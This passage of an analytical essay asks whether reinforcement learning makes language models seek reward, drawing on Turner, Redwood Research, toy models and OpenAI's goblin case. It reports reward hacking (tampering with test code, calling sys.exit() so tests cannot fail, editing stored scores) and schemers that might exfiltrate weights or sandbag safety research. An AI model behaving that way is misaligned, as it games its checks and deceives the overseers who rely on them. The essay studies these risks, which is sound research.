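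The distinction also reveals little about motive, since a model can game a specification out of habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. Another model might do the same because it has worked out that skipped tests don't count against it, and only that reasoning would be evidence of a general drive.

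A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may not have reward as its goal. Turner lists four possible explanations. The model may be using "reward" loosely, to mean doing the task well. It may be repeating a pattern from pretraining text, in which AIs reason about reward. It may want reward as a means to some other goal, or it may want reward for its own sake. In 2022, he argued against only the last of these.

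Some of these readings lead to different behavior. Suppose the coding model's user wants long comments and its grader favors short ones. A model that uses "reward" loosely should write long comments. A model repeating a familiar phrase might do either, since the phrase need not influence the code. A model that wants reward, as a means or as an end, should write short ones. To tell whether a model wants reward as a means or as an end, one would have to offer reward that defeats the goal it might otherwise serve. For example, a model that wants to avoid retraining could be offered reward that guarantees retraining. Turner wrote in 2025 that nobody knew how to test reliably why an AI acts as it does. The belief-changing experiments by Højmark and colleagues have since made it possible to measure whether a model sides with its grader or its user, though the researchers deliberately leave open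 whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake.

### Turner's predictions

Turner now thinks reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons:

- Pretraining text contains the stereotype that smart AIs always try to get reward. A model that comes to see itself as a smart AI may act accordingly.
- Shaping a language model's priorities has turned out to be easier than he expected, so he thinks it would be easy to make one prioritize reward on purpose. A developer could simply tell it to. Or the developer could generate answers under an instruction to maximize reward, then train the model on those answers with the instruction removed.
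- Models have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can reinforce reward-seeking thoughts.

He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer. To make this prediction falsifiable, he set out two questions and the conditions for answering yes to each.

The first requires a published result, in a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication, that meets three conditions. Given a clear choice between getting more reward and completing the task, the system must choose the reward more than 70% of the time across diverse kinds of task. The behavior must have come from standard reinforcement learning, not from an instruction to maximize reward or from training on demonstrations of doing so. And the system must try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by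 altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward, rather than just find an unintended way to complete the task.

The second question asks whether reinforcement learning alone is responsible. Answering yes requires a yes to the first question and at least one of three further findings. Researchers might replicate the result in a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI. They might show that the result persists after they remove the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AIs, using a method already shown to be reliable. Or they might trace the behavior to reinforcement learning through a credible analysis that rules out imitation of what a misaligned AI would do. If a model became a reward optimizer because it had read that AIs are reward optimizers, the answer could therefore be yes to the first question and no to the second.

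These conditions are hard to meet. A coding model could adjust its comments to suit each new grader, against its user's wishes, and still fail to meet them, because it never touches the reward signal and always completes the task. The wording also leaves some borderline cases. Moon and colleagues found that judge models are more likely to pass a program that has "correct code" written at the top. A model that learned to add the phrase might be deceiving the process that assigns its reward, or it might only be exploiting a flaw in the specification.

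### Agents that plan

Since September 2023, the essay has carried a note limiting its claims to model-free policy-gradient methods. Model-free methods learn directly which actions tend to work, while model-based methods learn to predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argues that the restriction removes most of the essay's interest, because capable AIs will plan.

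Gwern and Turner disagree even about AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, which chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. At each position it reaches, a network estimates the chance of winning. Gwern treats the network as a shortcut. With enough search, the program would reach the ends of games, where real results replace the estimates, so he thinks the system as a whole optimizes reward. He notes that such programs will give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin. Turner replies that the search mostly maximizes the network's estimates, which were learned from reward but might track something that went along with it, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would concede the point if most of the program's strength came from searching on the reward signal directly.

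AlphaZero's sacrifices are good evidence against a fixed drive to capture pieces, but they don't show whether it has a drive to win or a drive for reward, because every win in these games earns reward. AlphaZero also couldn't take Turner's test, because its search covers only positions on the board and not the computer that stores the result.

Gwern's other argument applies even to model-free training. In the example, a small network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. If the network receives no input, training teaches it to pull, say, the left lever. When the experimenter swaps the levers, it keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly reverses the habit. A second network has memory, receives its past rewards as input, and is trained through many swaps. After a new swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even though its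 weights are no longer changing.

Such a network can behave as though it were calculating the odds of a swap. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. Each failure is four times as likely if the levers have been swapped, so five failures in a row multiply the odds of a swap by 4⁵, or 1,024. That is just enough to outweigh initial odds of 1,000 to 1 against a swap. If the network also has an input that shows which lever is the good one, it can learn to switch without waiting for a failure.

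Model-free training produced both networks, but the one without memory behaves like a model with a specific proxy drive, while the one with memory behaves like a reward-seeker that passes the new-grader test. A language model doesn't normally receive its reward as input, but a coding model that runs tests during a task receives something close to it. The lever example doesn't produce a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because pulling a lever has no purpose apart from the reward, so the network has no task to give up.

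Planning doesn't guarantee the pursuit of reward either. When Gwern cited humans as planners who optimize reward, another reader replied that he would refuse to leave his family for a machine that supplied perfect experiences. Others suspect that people do optimize reward, but badly, and would do so more consistently if they were more capable. Whether a trained system pursues reward therefore depends on which information it receives and whether training required it to adjust when the source of reward changed, not on the kind of algorithm.

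### The weaker sense of seeking reward

Many people who say that reinforcement learning makes AIs "want reward" mean something different from what Turner means. One reader of the follow-up, who often makes such claims, explained that by "get reward" he means doing what would make an untampered reward function return a higher number. An AI that wants reward in this sense has no motive to overwrite its score. The reader asked what difference such a motive would make in practice, since a deployed model presumably has no reward signal to overwrite.

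Others thought it would make a considerable difference. A developer who expected a true reward optimizer would put more effort into securing the reward mechanism, and future models may keep learning from reward after deployment. One reader also found literal reward optimization quite plausible, given how many people become addicted to drugs.

A third group sees the evidence as favoring something broader than reward. One commenter described o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, as motivated to "solve the task", which could include tampering with the test code. He thought o3 would not seize control of its reward if it could, and that its motive probably doesn't extend far beyond certain kinds of coding. But he thought the task it pursued was closer to what earns reward than to what the user intended. He concluded that the evidence counts against pure reward optimizers and in favor of models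 becoming, at least partly, fitness-seekers, Redwood Research's term for models that pursue whatever causes training or developers to select them. Reward is one example.

Most accounts of reward-seekers use the weaker sense, including the definition by Højmark and colleagues given earlier. In one of their examples, a model asked for a random odd number comes across a note suggesting that the grader rewards even ones, and answers 4. The model ignored the user to please a grader, but it did not interfere with the reward signal. Applied to the coding model, the two definitions give different verdicts:

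| What the coding model does | Reward-seeker | Turner's reward optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Skips difficult tests out of habit, whatever the grader | No | No |
| Infers that unit tests are the grader and types in their answers | Yes | No |
| Writes short comments for the grader when the user wants long ones | Yes | No |
| Reliably edits its stored score instead of writing the code | Yes, unless this is only a trained habit | Yes |

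Someone who expects reward-seekers and someone who agrees with Turner could therefore predict the same behavior in the middle two rows. Olli Järviniemi reviewed *Reward is not the optimization target* favorably and later added that the essay is entirely compatible with reward-seeking behavior, which he considers very likely. He was less sure how strategic that behavior would become.

The general drive toward reward discussed here is also the weaker kind, so both of Turner's predictions could come true even if reward-seeking models were common. His argument from timing counted most directly against such a drive, but he has given it up for language models. His point about the red square still applies wherever a narrow habit earns just as much reward.

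## When training favors one general motive over many narrow ones

When a narrow habit and a general drive toward reward earn the same score, as in Turner's example of the red square, the score doesn't lead training to favor either. The outcome then depends on other factors, such as how often each motive affects behavior during training and how common it was at the start. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) tries to combine these factors in one framework. The framework treats a model's behavior as the product of many "cognitive patterns", meaning computations in the network that affect what the model does, and is meant to predict which of them training will strengthen.

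### How a motive gains influence

A pattern has influence to the extent that the model would behave differently without it. In principle, researchers could measure this by disabling the pattern, perhaps by setting some weights to zero, and checking how much the probabilities of the model's actions change. Reinforcement learning increases the influence of patterns that lead to well-rewarded actions. When the coding model is rewarded for writing a long comment, the update strengthens whatever led the model to write it, whether that was habit or reasoning about what the reward model scores highly. A motive that regularly causes well-rewarded behavior is "fit" in the framework's terms, by analogy with natural selection.

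In this framework, a motive's influence after training depends on both its fitness and "implicit priors", which cover everything besides reward that makes the motive more or less likely, including habits from pretraining. The essay compares this combination to Bayesian inference, where evidence shifts a starting probability. A motive that earns slightly less reward than its rivals can still end up with the most influence if it started far ahead and training stopped early.

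To judge how fit a motive is, the essay draws a graph of causes and effects for a coding agent. In simplified form, it is a chain:

the agent's actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward on the episode → influence in deployment → later consequences

An episode is one attempt at a task. Its reward determines how much the patterns behind the agent's actions will influence the model the company eventually deploys. The deployed model's behavior then has further consequences, such as money for the company, power for the model, or a large number of paperclips (the field's stock example of an arbitrary goal).

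One uses the graph by locating a goal on the chain and asking whether an agent that pursued it competently would increase its own influence. Goals slightly off the chain can also have high fitness. Suppose the training code copies each reward into a log file, and an agent's goal is a high logged number. Passing tests raises both the logged number and the reward used in training, so training favors this agent. If the agent later learns to edit the log directly, the logged number rises but the reward used in training doesn't, and the agent loses its advantage. A goal's fitness can therefore depend on what the agent can do.

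### Three families of motive that earn the most reward

The coding model earns 1 point for passing its tests, plus 0.6 if its comments are long or 0.4 if they are short. Suppose one task in 20 has a faulty test, which correct code fails. A model that just writes correct code with short comments then averages 1.35 points per task. A habit of writing long comments raises this to 1.55, and a further habit of giving faulty tests the output they expect raises it to 1.6, the maximum.

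This collection of habits is an optimal patchwork, one of three families of motive that the essay identifies as maximally fit. Each habit has to correlate with reward only in the situations that trigger it. The habit of satisfying faulty tests, for instance, has no effect on a task whose tests are all correct. The habits can therefore vary widely, and can include fixed rules and rote routines that don't aim at any outcome. The essay cites a model trained by Anthropic researchers that had a drive to exploit graders when it was coding but behaved well in chat.

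Fitness-seekers, the second family, aim for influence in deployment or for something just before it on the chain, such as reward. A reward-seeker also averages 1.6, but does so by working out what each grader rewards.

The third family consists of schemers, which seek reward as a means to a later goal. A schemer that wants paperclips needs influence in deployment to make them and reward to get that influence, so it also earns 1.6. But schemers can lose influence in ways the other families can't. A schemer might copy its weights out of the company's control, strike a deal with its developers or deliberately do poor safety research if that served its goal better than staying in favor. It might also mistake a test for a real opportunity to seize power, and get caught. A schemer can also have more than one goal. According to the essay, Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, occasionally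 schemed to protect animal welfare in some settings and its own harmlessness in others.

The framework has to allow for motives as narrow as "close every bracket", because otherwise it couldn't describe habits and goals in the same terms. But this also lets it describe any behavior as a collection of motives, so it makes predictions only when combined with claims about which motives are likely to develop.

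### What a general drive might aim at

"Reward" could mean several things to a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research distinguishes agents that want a high reward on the whole episode from agents that want a high return on their current action. In reinforcement learning, the return on an action taken at time t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount on later rewards. Basic policy-gradient training strengthens each action in proportion to its return, so return is slightly closer to selection than reward is. Other agents might want influence in deployment itself, whether or not it comes with reward.

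These aims usually recommend the same action, but an "honest test" can separate them. In such a test, developers truthfully offer an agent high reward for something they would not want it to do. Suppose a coding agent has three options, understands that the developers will look at its choice before deciding whether to deploy it, and faces a steep discount of γ = 0.5. The numbers are invented:

| Option | Reward now | Reward next step | Total on the episode | Return on this action | Deployed afterward? |
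|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a small exploit at once | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | No |
| Prepare a larger exploit | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5 | No |
| Do the task honestly | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Yes |

An agent that wants return on its current action uses the small exploit, while an agent that wants total reward over the episode prepares the larger exploit. An agent that wants influence in deployment does the task honestly, and so would a schemer or a model that behaves as its developers intend.

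Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. In that case, an agent that wants return behaves the same as one that wants reward on the episode, so training can't favor one over the other. But details of the training algorithm can still distinguish both from an agent that seeks influence. Some algorithms limit how much one update can change an action's probability, often to about 20%. An enormous reward then strengthens a motive no more than a fairly large reward does, so training may favor an agent that cares directly about its influence over one that gambles on enormous rewards.

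Testing before release adds another selection pressure, because developers won't deploy a model that visibly misbehaves. A test that honestly offers reward should expose a model that wants reward on the episode, provided the model believes the offer. But if developers keep retraining until the model passes, they may end up with a reward-seeker that no longer believes such offers, or with an influence-seeker that does the task honestly because it wants to be deployed. Redwood Research therefore regards reward-seekers as relatively easy to notice, and influence-seekers as a likely result of selecting against reward-seekers.

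Real models are unlikely to be such pure types. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) says that current models' misbehavior increasingly resembles fitness-seeking but is still somewhat incoherent, and that much of the danger will probably come from models that are only partly fitness-seeking.

### Why a broad motive might win

Training has many more chances to strengthen a drive to do whatever the grader rewards than a habit of pleasing one reward model, because the drive can affect behavior on every task and not only on those that one reward model grades.

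A general drive toward reward has the greatest advantage on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose the developers add tasks that reward fast code. A set of narrow drives concerning tests and comments doesn't include a habit of optimizing for speed, but the prompt includes a time limit, from which the model can infer that speed counts. Whenever it acts on that inference, it earns more reward, and the update strengthens both the habit of optimizing for speed and the more general habit of acting on inferences about graders. Another new kind of grader would strengthen the general habit again, whereas the speed habit would help only on tasks that reward speed.

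*The behavioral selection model* compares this to pretraining, in which a network learns from each passage of text both the passage itself and general rules that would help predict it. The general rules apply to more text, so they receive more updates. One reader replied that language models also memorize some of their training text word for word, and that larger models seem to memorize more of it. The comparison therefore supports a mixture of general and specific learning better than it supports a general drive alone.

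A broad motive may also be simpler, since a network might need fewer parameters to represent one goal than hundreds of habits. But the network as a whole isn't necessarily simpler, because acting on a goal like "do what the grader rewards" requires detailed knowledge of graders and the ability to reason about them, though pretraining supplies much of that knowledge.

Simplicity also doesn't favor reward-seeking over scheming, since a schemer has one overall goal too. Far more long-term goals would lead a model to scheme than there are kinds of fitness-seeking, so some people conclude that scheming is more likely. A commenter on the essay objected that counting possible goals proves nothing unless one also knows which goals neural networks tend to learn. During training, a schemer that wants paperclips also behaves the same as a model that simply wants reward. Its reasoning from paperclips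 to reward never changes its behavior, so nothing maintains that reasoning, and it may disappear, leaving a model that simply wants reward.

A general drive may also adapt faster than narrow ones, which would be an advantage in any training run whose graders keep changing. When a grader changes, a fitness-seeker only has to learn what the new one rewards and can then work out how to achieve it. Redwood Research expects such models to need very little training data to adjust.

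### Why narrow habits might win anyway

Habits take less computation than reasoning about reward. A model that writes long comments automatically doesn't have to work out what the reward model scores highly, and some developers penalize long reasoning. Even without a penalty, a network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps of computation it can do before producing each word. This gives habits an advantage but doesn't rule out a general drive, since a reward-seeker could rely on stored habits for most of its work and reconsider them only when something about the grader seemed different. Until it noticed a change, such a model would look like one with many narrow drives.

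A more serious obstacle to a general drive is that developers may use only a few kinds of grader. If every task uses unit tests, one fixed reward model or both, a model with a separate motive for each can earn full reward. Pressure toward a general drive depends on variety in what earns reward, which a large collection of tasks doesn't guarantee. Ten thousand coding tasks, for example, add little pressure if the same habits earn full reward on all of them.

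Limited exploration also favors whatever a model already does, because training hardly strengthens behavior that the model rarely produces. Training can itself make a strategy rare. In the essay's example, a model tries a crude exploit, is caught and penalized a few times, and then never tries a subtler version that would have worked. The more such accidents matter, the less one can predict by asking which motives would earn the most reward. By the essay's own account, its framework would then be of little help.

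In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that the order of training matters a good deal for small agents that navigate mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach an object with a particular color and shape, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it went to. Agents still valued features of their first target after the second stage, even when those features no longer earned reward. When the two targets shared a feature, agents came to value it more strongly and learned to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained to seek red crosses and then black crosses would rely mostly on shape.

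The same thing might happen in a language model if an early habit already earned most of the available reward, leaving little for a later motive to add. But the maze agents had no pretraining and no concept of a grader, and each faced at most two targets, so they could not realistically have developed a general drive toward reward. The experiment therefore shows how narrow values can block one another, but not how they would compete with a general drive.

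### A toy model of the competition

*The behavioral selection model* lists these considerations but doesn't say how many tasks it takes for breadth to make up for a low starting probability. An essay from March 2026, *Physics of RL*, examines this with a deliberately simple mathematical model. On each attempt at a task, a language model either reasons about reward or doesn't. Its expected reward is

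J = p·s + (1 − p)·l

where p is the probability that it reasons about reward, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it doesn't. The essay calls l the "local skill" because it comes from habits that may not help on other tasks. All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and each is a sigmoid, or S-shaped, function of its own latent variable. For example, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a can be any number. Let b and c be the latent variables behind s and l.

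What training does to each variable follows from a short derivation. A sigmoid p changes at the rate p(1 − p) as its latent variable changes, so if training moves each variable in proportion to its effect on J, and all three have the same learning rate, the speeds are:

- for a, behind the probability of reasoning about reward: p(1 − p)(s − l)
- for b, behind the skill at earning reward that way: p·s(1 − s)
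- for c, behind the local skill: (1 − p)·l(1 − l)

The speed at which a changes depends on s − l, the advantage of reasoning about reward. Without an advantage, training does not make the reasoning more common. The other two speeds depend on practice, so a model that rarely reasons about reward has few chances to get better at it.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the first expression. Suppose a model is a mixture of any number of fixed strategies, where strategy i has probability wᵢ and average reward rᵢ. Training moves the latent variable behind strategy i at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward of the mixture. With two strategies, this gives p(1 − p)(s − l) for the one that reasons about reward.

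Now suppose that the model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts, and that this raises its average reward from 0.2 to 0.6. So p = 0.01, s = 0.6 and l = 0.2. On one task:

- a starts rising at 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.004
- b starts rising at 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.002
- c starts rising at 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.158

Reasoning about reward triples the model's score. But at first, the local skill improves 40 times as fast as the reasoning spreads, because the model practices the local skill in 99% of its attempts.

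Suppose many tasks share the variable a, so that any increase in the likelihood of reasoning about reward on one task applies equally to all the others, but each task has its own s and l. With 40 tasks, a receives 40 updates of about 0.004, or about 0.158 in total, while each local skill still receives only its own 0.158. The starting speeds are now equal.

This comparison covers only starting speeds. As the local skills improve, reasoning about reward offers less of an advantage, and a changes more slowly. If we run the equations forward with 40 tasks, p rises to only about 4% before the local skills overtake reasoning about reward, and then it falls. With 60 tasks, p gets high enough in time to take practice away from the local skills, and the model ends up almost always reasoning about reward. A modest increase in task variety can therefore change which motive dominates.

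The number of tasks that makes the starting speeds equal is

N = l(1 − l) / [p(s − l)]

If p is ten times smaller, N is ten times larger, so a model that reasons about reward in one attempt in a thousand would need 400 tasks. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship for final outcomes. The critical diversity, which is the smallest number of tasks at which reasoning about reward comes to dominate, rises as the starting probability of that reasoning falls, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. Enough variety can therefore make the reasoning dominate, however rare it is at first. The essay reports the same pattern in simulations with up to 10,000 tasks, in which the model's starting skills varied by task and learning transferred more between more similar tasks.

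### What the toy model assumes

The scaling result holds when reasoning about reward gives an advantage at the start and carries over between tasks at least as well as the local skills do. In the main example, the reasoning carries over well and the local skills hardly at all. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic probably carries over very well too, although it has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of debugging, reading documentation and checking one's work. If the local skill were shared across all 40 tasks as fully as the variable a, it would start improving 40 times as fast as the reasoning spreads, the same ratio as with one task, so adding tasks would make no difference. The result therefore depends on how much of a model's competence is specific to particular tasks, and a great deal of a capable language model's competence is not.

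The same commenter also thought the model should include the resources each motive requires. If reasoning about reward works everywhere and local skills have to be learned one by one, then reasoning about reward takes fewer resources to reach the same performance, and training should favor it even if it starts out very weak. But if reasoning about reward works only by drawing on local skills, it uses extra resources for little benefit, and training should simply improve the skills. The second case applies to the coding model on ordinary tasks, because knowing that tests determine the score doesn't help a model that can't write the code. The first case applies better when the grader has some unusual preference that the model can infer.

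The toy model also assumes that practice at one of the two approaches never improves the other. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, and that reasoning about reward would win more easily if it could build on local skills as they improve. The model also assumes that every attempt falls into one of two categories and that both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score.

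On a single task, training can come to favor reasoning about reward over a specific drive, even if it has no advantage at the start, as long as the model gets better at it quickly enough. The model might improve quickly because thinking about the grader leads it to try more effective strategies. One reader noted that it is also plausible that the model learns faster with a specific drive, since that drive may direct attention to the strategies that work best in its own setting.

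The toy model is most useful for identifying what to measure: how much reasoning about reward helps, how fast each skill improves and how well each carries over. The essay proposes training small language models with these quantities set deliberately, because existing training runs are too complicated for researchers to isolate them. Højmark and colleagues found that sensitivity to graders rises during ordinary training, which fits the prediction but doesn't show that variety caused the rise.

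### When the motives earn equal reward

In the toy model, reasoning about reward starts with a higher score, but often it has no such advantage. A coding model that habitually passes its tests and writes long comments already scores 1.6, and it would score the same by reasoning about its grader. Training on a wider variety of such tasks would not favor the general drive.

When a general drive and a narrow habit earn the same reward, which one training favors depends mostly on how common each was at the start. Suppose a model acts on the general drive in 1% of attempts and on the habit in 3%. Both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0, so the average reward is 0.04. By the formula wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), the variable behind the drive rises at 0.01 × 0.96 = 0.0096, and the variable behind the habit rises at 0.03 × 0.96 = 0.0288. Both become more common, but the habit's lead grows. Barzdukas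 and colleagues prove that the ratio between two equally rewarded strategies keeps growing in favor of whichever was more common at the start, as long as some other strategy earns less.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (July 2026), from the AI safety research group Geodesic, calls this "rich-get-richer" learning and shows that luck can have the same effect. Real training estimates each update from a limited sample of attempts. If two strategies start equally common but one happens to appear more often in the first few samples, that strategy can take a lead that later training enlarges. In Geodesic's simulations, runs with the same starting point ended with very different mixtures of strategies, especially when each update was large and based on few attempts.

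Geodesic also simulated a model with an aligned motive and a misaligned one that produce the same behavior in training but different behavior outside it. The learning curves were the same whichever motive was more common at the start, but the more common one later controlled behavior in new situations.

A motive's early lead is less likely to last when another motive earns more reward. In another simulation, honest work solved 80% of the tasks and cheating always succeeded. When cheating was rare at first, the simulated model worked honestly for some time but switched to cheating after enough further training. By the same logic, a set of narrow motives that misses a little reward is stable only if training ends soon enough or never samples the better alternative. Geodesic's simulations involve a single task, so they leave out the advantage a broad motive has when it is useful on many tasks.

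Barzdukas and colleagues tested this kind of selection on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They trained it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse, although the questions themselves were the same. At first the model chose each character about half the time. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions labeled A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of which character gave them. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labeled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labeled B.

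Training had made one existing pattern of behavior more common, and that pattern included the refusals. The model could still answer those questions. The result also held for larger models and for a setup with 20 characters, each of which answered questions under three of six labels. Training on three labels made the model behave like the one character who answered all three, and accuracy on the other three labels fell to zero.

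In this last experiment, the character that did well on every kind of training task won, as the argument from breadth predicts. But the researchers had built named characters into the model beforehand, and they describe the setup as a simplified special case of the behavioral selection model. Ordinary pretrained models may not contain such neatly separated motives, in which case training could strengthen parts of several at once.

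### Planting a harmless motive before training

If starting odds have this much effect, developers could try to set them deliberately. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) proposes giving a model a harmless desire to score well before reinforcement learning begins. A spillway is a channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. The hope is that when graders reward cheating, as they sometimes will, training will strengthen this desire instead of something more dangerous, such as a wish for long-term power.

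The planted motive would be a desire to score well on the current task, by whatever criteria the developers describe. Redwood compares it to a student's desire for good grades. The student takes pride in work that meets the teacher's standards, even if the teacher records the wrong mark, and has no interest in breaking into the school's computer. Developers could instill the motive through the written specification of the model's character, invented documents that describe it, or examples of the model reasoning in the desired way.

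The motive should also be easy to satisfy. After training, developers would tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does, as long as it behaves safely. A coding model that couldn't pass its tests honestly would then gain nothing by cheating, and its other motives would determine what it did. If those were good, it would keep trying to fix the code and admit failure if it couldn't. This works only if the model believes its developers and its good motives have survived training, even though training never required them.

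In the toy model, the proposal raises the starting probability, p. With the same skills as before, raising p from 1% to 20% reduces the number of tasks needed for equal starting speeds from 40 to two. The proposal should therefore make a general drive more likely to be reinforced by the reward for cheating before separate cheating habits form.

The plan fails to the extent that such habits form anyway. For example, some models learn to end a program early with the command sys.exit() so that no test can fail. Promising a maximum score removes the reason to do this if the model is trying to raise its score, but has no effect if the model does it by reflex. Redwood suggests occasionally reversing the reward during training and telling the model about it, so that a fixed habit would lose reward while a model that followed the stated criteria would not. It also expects reflexive cheating to be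 easier to spot and train away.

Developers already use a related method called inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model in the training prompt that exploiting the grader is acceptable. Cheating then counts as following instructions, so the model is less likely to learn from it that it is the sort of AI that disobeys. But the prompt works only if the model keeps attending to it, and the model may learn during training to ignore an instruction that never changes. Redwood Research sees the planted motive as a second layer of protection, because the motive changes the model's dispositions before training starts and doesn't rely on a prompt.

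The planted motive could also do harm. It might make the model cheat earlier and more often, which would interfere with learning useful skills. It might displace the good motives that are supposed to guide the model once it is satisfied. A model that learned its skills by pursuing a high score might stop trying hard when the score no longer depended on its work, and if developers restored the incentive, the cheating could return. A unified desire to score well is also better suited to planning in unfamiliar situations than a collection of reflexes, so it could make the model more capable of deception. Redwood recommends the approach mainly for developers who doubt that they can produce an aligned model another way, and was already running experiments when it published the proposal.

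## Narrow habits that outlive the reward that produced them

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins. This harmless behavior is the best-documented case of a narrow habit spreading beyond the reward that produced it in a commercial language model.

### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) dates the goblin habit to GPT-5.1, or possibly a little earlier. After that model's launch in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the overall level didn't seem alarming at the time.

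The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose for the model. Nerdy's prompt told the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension, and the parts of it that OpenAI published don't mention creatures. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

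OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions of creatures became more common in samples with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

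OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 had. Its training data contained many mentions of both and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the creature mentions and published a command for users who wanted them back.

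### What the goblins imply about motive

The model could tell from the presence or absence of the Nerdy prompt whether the Nerdy reward was likely to apply. A reward-seeker with accurate beliefs about its graders would have mentioned goblins more often under that prompt, but would have had no reason to do so elsewhere. The habit still spread to responses without the prompt, as one would expect of a specific proxy drive.

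The equal proportional increases also fit a habit shared across contexts. Suppose "goblin" appears in 1% of Nerdy responses and 0.01% of others, and training changes a weight in a way that triples the odds of the word everywhere. The rates become about 2.9% and 0.03%, so both nearly triple. A drive that depended on the Nerdy grader would have raised only the rate in Nerdy responses.

Even if the goblins had appeared only in Nerdy responses, this would not have shown that the model was seeking reward, because a habit triggered only by the Nerdy prompt would have produced the same pattern.

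The stale-proxy test is stricter than this comparison because the habit has to persist even when it is known to lower reward. OpenAI doesn't report whether mentioning goblins lowered the reward for ordinary responses. If it didn't, a reward-seeker might have kept an existing habit, but this habit became more common in responses that the Nerdy reward never scored. A reward-seeker would have behaved this way only if it wrongly believed that its other graders also rewarded goblins.

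One could test that possibility by telling the model that the grader for ordinary chat penalizes goblins while the user enjoys them. The instruction in Codex doesn't test it, because a model with a goblin habit and a reward-seeker can both obey an order to suppress goblins. The model may also have been partly right about its other graders. The audit identified the reward that favored creatures most consistently, but others may have favored them slightly, for instance a general reward model that scores whimsical metaphors higher.

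### The recycled outputs

A more serious problem is that OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict example responses word by word, much as it does in pretraining. If the examples contain goblins, the model learns to write about goblins, regardless of how a grader would score those responses. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made creatures more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs became training examples, and the model then produced creatures even more readily.

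A reward-seeking model would also pick up the word from such examples. The goblins in GPT-5.5 might have come entirely from imitation, so they are weak evidence about the motives that reinforcement learning produces.

The parallel rise in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt is better evidence because OpenAI tracked it during training. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. If the tracked training was all reinforcement learning, imitation can't explain the rise, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it was, and it reports no comparison run without recycled outputs. Most likely, a reward for one kind of response still created a habit in others, and later imitation strengthened it. This counts against the idea that the model's choice of words follows accurate beliefs about its graders. It is little evidence about whether the same model reasons about unit tests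 when it writes code.

It also fits the earlier expectation that proxy drives will form where the model can't infer what earns reward. A reader of the published parts of the Nerdy prompt could guess that its grader rewarded playfulness, but probably couldn't guess that it rewarded mentions of goblins.

A forum essay from May 2026, *the goblins are the paperclips*, calls the episode the cleanest evidence yet for the mechanics behind the thought experiment about an AI that fills the world with paperclips. It argues that a narrow reward and shared parameters are enough to spread a behavior to unrelated contexts, without any agent or strategy. The essay includes the recycling of outputs in this mechanism, which is reasonable for explaining what a whole training pipeline produces but not for explaining what reinforcement learning does to motives. It also notes that the goblins were easy to find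 because anyone can search for a noun, while a slight shift in how often a model calls a tool or how confident it sounds would be much harder to notice. The essay therefore suggests that such leakage is probably far more common than the known cases, which is plausible but has not been measured.

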